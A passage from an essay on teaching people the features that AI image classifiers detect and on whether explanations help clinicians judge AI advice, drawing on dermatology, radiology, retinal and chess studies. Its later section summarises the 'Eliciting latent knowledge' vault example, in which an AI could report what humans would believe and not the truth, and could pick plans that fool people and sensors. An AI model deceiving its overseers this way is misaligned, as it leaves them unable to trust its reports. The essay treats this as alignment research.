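Two problems could make these features hard to teach. First, the features may depend on the training run. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states its finding, "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features". A unit that disappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder is a poor candidate for a lesson. Second, hospitals prepare and scan their slides differently, and a unit could respond to those differences.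 *EXPOSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that remain stable across images from different sources.

Naming a unit gets researchers roughly as far as they were with TAF in 2021, before anyone had tested it on whole tumours. They would still have to find out whether people can recognise the unit's feature, whether two readers agree on it, and whether the readers' ratings predict anything about patients.

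### Black holes and butterflies

In the colon cancer studies, people learned from real examples and a description. Chiquier and colleagues tested whether generated images would teach people better. Their method, DIFFusion, changes an image from one class to another while changing as little else as possible.

One task was to distinguish two kinds of simulated black hole, which differ in how magnetic fields affect the gas flowing in. Astronomers had no established list of visible differences between them. The other task was to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, which look very similar.

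The volunteers were students with no knowledge of either subject, and their reward was baked goods. Chiquier and colleagues divided them into three groups of ten, and each group had three minutes to study:

- The first group looked at ordinary labelled images of both classes.
- The second spent one minute on those images and two minutes on videos in which one class turned into the other. A rival image-editing method had made the videos.
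- The third did the same as the second, but with videos made by DIFFusion.

Everyone then labelled 50 images, half from each class. The table gives each group's average score and, after the ± sign, the spread among its members.

| Group | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% ± 13.7 | 61.6% ± 22.8 |
| Rival method's videos | 77.2% ± 11.5 | 62.8% ± 16.8 |
| DIFFusion's videos | 90.8% ± 4.8 | 87.8% ± 10.4 |

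The DIFFusion group did significantly better than the group with ordinary images on both tasks (P = 0.016 and 0.004). Its scores were also more consistent, with nine of the ten people getting more than 80% on the butterflies.

On the butterflies, DIFFusion and the rival method both always changed the classifiers' prediction, yet the rival videos taught people no more than ordinary photographs did. Viceroys have a dark line across the wing that monarchs lack. DIFFusion added the line when it turned a monarch into a viceroy, but the rival method did not. Researchers who report only how often their counterfactual images change a prediction have therefore not shown that the images explain anything to people.

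The butterfly task provides less evidence about teaching unknown features, because entomologists already use the line to tell the species apart. None of the groups was told about the line. A single sentence pointing it out might have worked as well as the videos, much as Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet worked for teaching people to sex chicks.

The black hole example is closer to the problem of hidden features. The videos drew attention to a bright ring that is more prominent in one kind of black hole and to wisps of gas that are more even in the other. According to Chiquier and colleagues, experts had not identified these differences. But students who saw only ordinary images got 79% right after three minutes, so the differences can't have been very hard to see. The ophthalmologists in Vancouver, by comparison, did little better than guessing before their lesson.

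None of the teaching tasks used medical images. Chiquier and colleagues did use DIFFusion on cross-sectional scans of the retina, where it flattened the bumps that drusen cause, but they did not try to teach anyone with the results. Eye doctors already recognise those bumps, and it is still not known whether such videos could teach a doctor a sign that no doctor knows.

### Chess plans that grandmasters had missed

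The best chess programs have played better than any person for decades, so they may well contain knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of its knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

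The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal numbers, or activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers compared its activations along the preferred line (z⁺) with those along a worse line (z⁻). They then searched for a list of weights v that satisfied two conditions:

- v · z⁺ is higher than v · z⁻ at every step of the two lines
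- as many of the weights as possible are zero

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose AlphaZero had only three activations, with values 3, 1 and 2 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 4 in the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the worse one, so they separate the two using only the first activation. In the real network, one layer has 16,384 activations, and the same weights have to separate the preferred line from several worse ones.

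To find the concepts that were useful for teaching, the researchers first tried them on an AI student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves in the relevant positions. They trained the student on positions that illustrated one concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. It improved much more than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

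Next, Schut and colleagues tested each concept for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero patterns rebuilt it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter is reasonable, but it can't guarantee that a concept is new to people. The researchers accept that their concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

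The grandmasters' lesson had three phases. They first solved four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the continuations AlphaZero selected for the same puzzles, without a name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

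Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be a very clear result. But that standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement may still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

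In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to make a threat that provoked the opponent into moving a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move slightly exposed the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

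The grandmasters could see every piece in the chess puzzles, so the difficulty was knowing what to consider. They could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, but one still called an idea "hard to spot" afterwards. The researchers also struggled to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common.

### How the lessons compare

| | Visible once pointed out? | Control group? | Outcome independent of the model? | Did the skill last? |
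|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour adipose feature | Yes | No | Yes for survival, no for the patch test | Not tested |
| Black holes and butterflies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| AlphaZero's chess plans | Partly | No | No | Not tested |

People could see or follow all of these features once shown them, but the researchers had largely selected the features for that. Wulczyn and colleagues followed up a cluster with a distinctive appearance, and Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their concepts before showing any to a grandmaster. The results show that some of what a model has found can be taught, but not how much. None of the studies tried to teach anything like the pancreatic textures that REDMOD measures, which radiologists cannot see even when they know the formula.

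The lack of a control group is most serious for the chess study. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a series of surprising solutions could have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general, but they argue that players at this level already do so. A direct test would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions between the two sets of puzzles. The researchers made this comparison with their AI student but not with people.

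In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices practised diagnosing cancer from scans while an AI marked each nodule and gave the probability that it was malignant. When they later read new scans without the AI, they did better than a control group that had practised without it. The benefit was smaller than in an earlier experiment in which the AI also displayed diagnostic features. So people seem to learn a good deal from examples with reliable answers, and explanations probably add something. The Vancouver retinal lesson had no such control group.

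A test is most convincing when the right answer doesn't come from the model. A patient's survival and a butterfly's species are facts regardless of what a model predicts. But the grandmasters scored a point for choosing AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well they imitated it. AlphaZero is so strong that its move is usually good, but researchers could check the grandmasters' moves by evaluating them with a different chess program or by having the positions played out to see who wins.

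Nobody in these studies took a second test weeks or months later. The pathologists in Monza come closest, since they scored slides from December 2021 to February 2022, but L'Imperio and colleagues don't report whether the pathologists' agreement changed during that period. Asking the same two pathologists to score some of the slides again, without first reviewing the examples, would be an easy way to find out whether they still recognise the feature.

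## Whether explanations help clinicians judge an AI's advice

Clinicians who use an AI at work may not be taught what it has learned. The AI gives a diagnosis, perhaps with a heat map or a written reason, and the clinician decides whether to follow it. The clinician can make a mistake by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance).

An explanation that helps clinicians judge an AI's advice should make them less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. If it only makes the advice more convincing, they will accept more of it, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers can tell these effects apart only in trials where the AI is sometimes wrong.

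### Skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice on photographs of skin. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis. One group saw only that and its confidence, while the others also got a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of them. People got 69.7% right without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell.

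| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations make people trust the advice without helping them judge it. The small difference between the heat map and no explanation could be due to chance, but the language model's explanations significantly increased the contrast between right and wrong advice (P = 0.035).

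They still gave the best overall result, because the AI was usually right:

average change = (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = +7.7 points

If the AI had been wrong about half the photographs and people had reacted the same way, they would have lost about 3.9 points with these explanations and 3.0 points without them.

The language model rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Unlike a dermatologist, most people couldn't judge how much that matters.

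In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. This was much harder, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the language model's explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

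Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. Lead author Orson Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, written when Nature Medicine published the study in 2026, that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate, and one who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before.

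The study's measure of deference has a similar problem, because it partly reflects how hard the task was. It counts people as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and so be labelled deferential. This also weakens the finding that deferential people did worse without the AI, since anyone who often gets the answer wrong is more likely to be labelled deferential.

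It may also matter whether clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Participants who did so had about the same final accuracy as those who saw the AI's first. But among physicians who got the language model's explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis first.

### Right advice that doctors reject

Under-reliance on AI did more damage than over-reliance in a trial on brain scans, although over-reliance gets more attention. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which appeared in The Lancet Digital Health. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They read the scans without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

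Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) seem to describe the same trial in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They report that uncertain readers tended to reject correct advice, and that the marks made this less common. The marks helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

In the brain-scan trial, when readers saw correct advice with marks, their odds of a right answer were 1.84 times as high as without AI. That would raise a reader who gets 80% right alone to 88%. But this figure compares marked advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself, which can be large. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, an AI's predictions cut ten sonographers' average error in estimating the age of a pregnancy from 23.5 days to 15.7. Neither account of the brain-scan trial gives the readers' accuracy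 when the advice was wrong, so we can't rule out that the marks also made wrong advice more convincing.

Under-reliance may have done more harm partly because there were more chances for it. Each reader saw about 40 pieces of correct advice and only ten of incorrect advice. A reader who rejected 10% of the correct advice would make four errors, while one who accepted 30% of the incorrect advice would make three. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily be the bigger problem.

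Other studies also find that doctors make too little use of AI. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals, across six kinds of diagnosis, made their own decisions before seeing the AI's answer. The advice raised their accuracy by only two points, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, and that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

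They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Suppose the odds of disease start out even, and a radiologist and an AI each put them at 4 to 1 after reading an X-ray. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1. But if both are responding to the same shadow, the odds are still about 4 to 1.

### Heat maps on mammograms

The best evidence that an explanation can protect doctors from wrong advice comes from a study of breast radiologists that Filippo Pesapane led in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases: alone, with an AI's rating, and with the rating plus a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

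| When radiologists saw the AI's rating | Misled without heat map | Misled with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After a first decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Wrong advice misled the radiologists half as often when they had the heat maps. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, but two people at each level of experience are too few to support a firm conclusion. On the mammograms with unaltered ratings, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with the AI and heat maps.

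Some of the improvement could be due to practice. The heat maps came in the last phase, when the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms and had some experience with the AI, although at least a month passed between phases.

The errors may also have been easier to catch because the researchers created them by altering the ratings by hand. If the heat maps still came from the AI's original analysis, they may not have matched the false ratings. When a classifier makes its own mistake, the heat map comes from the same calculation and may well make the mistake look reasonable.

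A heat map is less useful when the AI misses a cancer, because there may be nothing highlighted for the radiologist to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that mammograms were clear. Eye tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at the cancers.

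### Reasons in words

A written explanation can give a radiologist more to check than a highlighted area. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and the other radiologists got a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

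| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The ranked list's accuracy is that of its top diagnosis. The last two columns cover cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were both right or both wrong.

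Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think this format helped radiologists spot the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with step-by-step reasons as with only the brief answer. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in different formats.

Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. On cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists got 94.0% right with the step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the brief answer, not a significant difference. In a separate analysis of all cases, adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists did significantly better with the step-by-step reasons (P = 0.016).

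The ranked list did the most harm when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that seeing five options made the radiologists less likely to consider others. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

### Older trials

Earlier trials also give mixed results. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Jabbour and others reported in JAMA in 2023 that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

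*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* is more encouraging, but it doesn't test the harder task of recognizing wrong advice. The study recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Marks on the X-ray raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be chance, and they had less room to improve. All the advice was correct, so a physician who blindly followed it would have got every case right.

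Two other studies found that clinicians did better when AI advice came with explanations than when it didn't. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy in diagnosing melanoma by 2.8 points. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations must have reduced false alarms. We would expect this if radiologists looked at the places the AI had marked and saw that they were harmless.

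### Checking the answer

A theory that predates most of these trials may explain why their results differ. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld want people and AI together to do better than either would alone, which an explanation can't achieve if it simply persuades people to copy the AI.

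In their example, an AI says there is a way through a maze. A person who gets only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because there may be another way through even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

Being able to check an answer makes even a poor AI useful. Suppose a person gets 80% of problems right and an AI gets 10% right. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and solve the rest themselves:

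team accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't establish whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film is terrible. An AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, but the answer is wrong. An AI can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer.

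One paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and the team didn't do better. In the other three, the team did better but would have done so without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but the researchers decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they could have known the results when they did so. Nearly all the tasks were outside medicine.

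The newer medical trials mostly fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them. Members of the public couldn't tell whether an irregular border suggested melanoma, so the explanations could persuade them but not help them check the AI's advice. Marks on a brain scan show a radiologist where to look for blood, which can make the radiologist willing to give a diagnosis in a doubtful case.

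The mammogram heat maps are a harder case, because Fok and Weld say such explanations usually don't allow checking. They also say that whether an explanation allows checking depends on the person and the task, and a breast radiologist can examine a highlighted spot and decide whether it looks like cancer. But if we call an explanation "checkable" whenever it turns out to help, no result could disprove the theory. A fairer test would have other experts rate, before the trial begins, how easily readers could check each explanation, then see whether those ratings predict who benefits.

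### When the reader cannot recognise the feature

All of these trials used diseases that clinicians can learn to see, so the benefits they found from marks and heat maps are weak evidence that these would help with features clinicians can't see. As Fok and Weld point out, people can check an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one. For example, someone who doesn't know that a path through a maze can't cross a wall can't check the path by looking at it.

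If a heat map highlights the optic disc as the reason for classifying a retina as male, an ophthalmologist who looks there sees only a normal disc. A generated image could show the ring around the disc darkening as the prediction moves towards "male". That is more specific, but the ophthalmologist could check the prediction only after being taught that a darker ring is more common in men, how reliable the sign is, and how to tell whether this patient's ring is dark.

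A map can still sometimes reveal that the AI relied on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of a scan. But a map that highlights the pancreas doesn't show that the patient has cancer.

When an AI reads a feature that specialists cannot see, they are in much the same position as the public in the skin experiment. Before their lesson, the Vancouver ophthalmologists were no better than novices at telling men's retinas from women's. We should therefore be wary of assuming that medical training would protect specialists from a convincing but wrong explanation.

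Specialists could also make the opposite mistake and reject a flag because they see nothing wrong. That would often be a poor reason to reject a flag from REDMOD, which is designed to find cancers on scans that look normal.

Teaching the cue helps only as much as the cue allows. After their lesson, the ophthalmologists picked the man's retina in about 66% of pairs. Poplin and colleagues' network would do so in 97%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree in about 35% of pairs:

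- network right, ophthalmologist wrong: 0.97 × 0.34 = 33%
- network wrong, ophthalmologist right: 0.03 × 0.66 = 2%

The network would be right in about 94% of the disagreements, so an ophthalmologist who overruled it would nearly always be wrong. Agreement would raise the chance that the network was right only from 97% to 98%. For the weaker network that the Vancouver group explained, which had an AUC of 0.73 on the hospital photographs, the ophthalmologist would be right in 42% of disagreements. A weak cue can help doctors check a weak classifier but not a very accurate one, which they would have to judge mainly by how well it had done on other patients.

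None of these trials tested advice based on a hidden feature, and the AI-PACED trial of REDMOD won't either, because it keeps the AI's results and the radiologists' reports separate. A direct test could use the retinal lesson. Before and after the lesson, ophthalmologists would judge pairs of retinas, each pair shown with a network's answer that is sometimes wrong. Half of the ophthalmologists would also see a generated image of the cue. If the verification argument is right, the images should help them reject wrong answers only after they have learned what to look for.

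## Whether knowledge beyond the experts can be made checkable

An explanation helps a clinician judge an AI's advice only if the clinician can check the explanation, and nobody can check a hidden feature just by looking at the image. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. The paper is about systems far more capable than image classifiers, but much of its argument about how explanations go wrong also applies to medical images.

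### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's many devices to keep thieves out, using plans too complicated for a person to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI learns to choose plans whose footage they would approve of.

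Suppose one plan ends with a convincing fake in the diamond's place, and the footage looks perfect. The predictor could hardly have predicted this footage without somehow representing the swap. Christiano and colleagues say a model "knows" something in this sense. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but that its output doesn't reveal.

To extract this information, developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't follow.

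Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
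|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| Someone swaps it for a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can't reliably label the perfect fake, so the training data contain only the other two kinds of case, where the reporters agree. Training even favours the human simulator if people make mistakes. If they mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980.

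Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. One person proposes a method, another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, and one such situation is enough to rule the method out. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then supplies the true answers. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of and still misses one based on physics nobody understands.

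AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be practical, because training a network to predict something may take much less computing than finding an explanation that people can follow. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A program that could also explain why a protein folds in a particular way might take far more computing to train. People could instead try to adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

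### From the vault to the retina

In the imaging studies, the classifier corresponds to the predictor, because it detects something in the image that people haven't found. An explanation method such as StylEx corresponds to the reporter, and a panel of experts corresponds to the people who judge the answers. The easy cases are signs doctors already know, such as the spokes of a cataract or the narrowed arteries of high blood pressure.

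The comparison shows a weakness in testing explanation methods on familiar signs. StylEx and the panel did well on cataracts, but we would expect that whether the whole procedure reveals whatever a classifier uses or only what doctors can recognise. The results would differ only for hidden features, where the experts can't say whether the explanation is right.

In other ways, medicine is easier than the vault, because it often has a record of the true answer, such as a registry entry or a later diagnosis. Christiano and colleagues say that having true answers to cases people would misjudge would favour the direct translator, although they don't think this is enough in the worst case. But a medical record can confirm only the classifier's answer, not the feature that led to it.

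A medical classifier also has a much narrower task. The vault's predictor has to track thieves, cameras and diamonds, whereas a classifier that predicts sex only has to output one probability. Its training doesn't require it to represent the optic disc as a doctor would. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on plain facts about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, and on models that represent the concepts in the question. A doctor who asks why the classifier predicts "male" is asking about the classifier itself, and the true answer might be a sum of thousands of brightness values that no sentence can describe.

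The bias towards familiar explanations enters after StylEx has found the attributes, when an expert chooses which ones to discuss and the panel puts them into words. No one trained StylEx itself to please ophthalmologists, but the expert and the panel report what a person would conclude from the images, as a human simulator does. For example, the panel's first explanation of corneal arcus made medical sense but was wrong.

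Other methods are more exposed to this bias. DiffEx starts with a list of properties from a language model, so it favours features people have already written about. Language models that explain a diagnosis in words resemble the vault's reporter even more closely, because developers usually train them partly on people's ratings of their answers.

The vault case is also harder because the AI searches for plans that look good to people, so it will tend to find any trick that fools them. A retinal classifier doesn't choose its patients or control the camera. Researchers do search for counterfactual images, but they look for ones that change the classifier's answer, so the search is more likely to fool the classifier than the doctor.

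### Checks that don't rely on the expert's eye

Researchers can check a suggested feature without asking an expert whether it looks right. They can measure it in new patients, alter it in existing images, look for it with another instrument, or teach it to people and test them. For example, software can measure the darker ring around the optic disc in men, even though ophthalmologists don't notice it.

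Measuring a feature in new patients shows whether it really goes with the outcome. Only five of the Vancouver group's 14 predictions passed two such tests. For diseases, this kind of check can be slow. REDMOD, the pancreatic classifier, had a sensitivity of 73% on 63 future cancers. To estimate its sensitivity to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300:

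number of cancers = 1.96² × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.05² ≈ 303

At a three-year risk of 3%, they would have to follow about 10,000 people for three years.

Testing on new patients won't reveal a confounder that is also present among them. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, an X-ray's exposure will predict illness in new patients too. Measuring the ring in new patients also can't show whether the classifier uses it.

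Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a feature by altering it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the colour of skin images. A good way to test the ring would be to darken it in one copy of a retinal photograph and darken another part of the retina by the same amount in a second copy, to check that the classifier isn't reacting to any edit at all.

Like the deletion tests on saliency maps, this test can miss a feature if the classifier finds the same information elsewhere in the image. A large effect on the prediction also doesn't show that the feature differs between real patients. Researchers therefore need both tests, and the combination of results matters:

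| | Altering it changes the prediction | Altering it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **It differs between patients** | The classifier probably uses a real difference | The classifier doesn't use it, or has a substitute |
| **It doesn't differ between patients** | It is probably a quirk of the classifier | It is probably a false lead |

Even a feature that passes both tests may explain very little of what the classifier does. An AUC of 0.97, which Poplin and colleagues' network reached, corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 2.66 between men and women. The ring has a d of 0.24. Suppose the network uses the ring, and the ring is independent of everything else it uses. If researchers then compared only men and women with equally dark rings, the network would still have

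remaining d = √(2.66² − 0.24²) = 2.65

and its AUC would fall only from 0.970 to 0.969. Matching men and women on all five of the Vancouver group's confirmed cues would lower it to about 0.967, if those cues were independent too. Researchers who say they have explained a classifier should report how well it still performs after this kind of matching.

Another instrument can show whether a feature corresponds to something in the body. For example, the vessels of the choroid may look more visible in men in fundus photographs. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to make cross-sectional scans of the eye, can measure how thick the choroid is. A difference that appears in both the photographs and the scans is unlikely to come from the fundus camera's colour settings.

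A second instrument would be like an extra camera in the vault. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a way to fool all of them. This objection doesn't apply to a retinal classifier, because it has no influence over an OCT scan.

OCT could still miss a difference that is only in colour. It also can't remove confounders that come from the patient. For example, if men's retinas look different because men tend to have longer eyes, both instruments may pick up the effect of eye length.

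A microscope, the obvious second instrument for checking REDMOD, could show what the texture looks like once there is a tumour, but it might not show what REDMOD detected before there was one. REDMOD flagged patients a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while surgeons remove pancreatic tissue after diagnosis, when it may have changed a great deal. Doctors also have no medical reason to take samples from healthy people for comparison.

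Finally, researchers can teach people the feature, test them on new images, and check their answers against patients' records. A good result shows that people can get useful information from the image, but not which information they use. To find out whether they rely on the ring, for example, researchers could include pairs in which the man's ring and the woman's are equally dark. If people use only the ring, their accuracy on those pairs should fall to about 50%.

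Experts may be able to check a feature that they will never be able to see. Radiologists would probably fail to learn REDMOD's textures by eye, but researchers could still measure those textures in new patients, alter them in scans and compare them with tissue. So if clinicians are taught a feature and still can't see it, that is only weak evidence that the feature isn't real.

The 2021 worry about the effort explanations take also seems most relevant to teaching. Training the best retinal network took far more photographs than the Vancouver group's measurements did, but nobody had to name, define or measure any cues.

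### The case for validation alone

Some critics argue that medicine shouldn't demand explanations from AI at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They could use both drugs because patients got better. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a classifier is accurate and whether using it helps patients, and should use it only for tasks it has been tested on.

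Convincing explanations in medicine have also turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from coming back, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many people expected to protect against lung cancer, ended early because the people who took them developed lung cancer and died at higher rates.

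The same critics point out that doctors often cannot explain their own judgement. A radiologist may sense that a mammogram is abnormal without being able to say why. If a hospital rejects an accurate classifier because nobody understands it and uses a less accurate one instead, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result.

An explanation can also mislead people about what a model is for. One model of deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Fewer of them did die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The model was right about who would die under normal care, although its rating of asthma patients looked like a dangerous mistake. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed intensive care. Critics of explanation conclude that a model should be tested for the exact decision it will support. But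 a hospital that hadn't looked at what the model had learned about asthma might not have noticed that it was about to use the model for the wrong decision.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues more narrowly that current methods of explaining AI are unlikely to build trust, make the AI's decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues use "ersatz understanding" to mean the false impression of understanding that an after-the-fact explanation can give.

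These arguments are especially strong for hidden features, which doctors can't compare with anything they already know. If a large trial showed that patients lived longer when doctors acted on REDMOD's flags, a radiologist would have a good reason to act on one even if the pancreas looked normal. A detailed explanation without such a trial would be a much weaker reason to act.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this is a false choice. They want thorough testing for every medical AI, and treat the need for explanations as a separate question. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors see. An explanation can help researchers discard an implausible model before they spend money on a trial, or choose which characteristics to balance between the trial's groups. Cinà and colleagues also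 reject the comparison with drugs and compare medical AI to X-ray machines instead. Only specialists may operate those machines, and they need some knowledge of how the machines work to control the ways they can fail.

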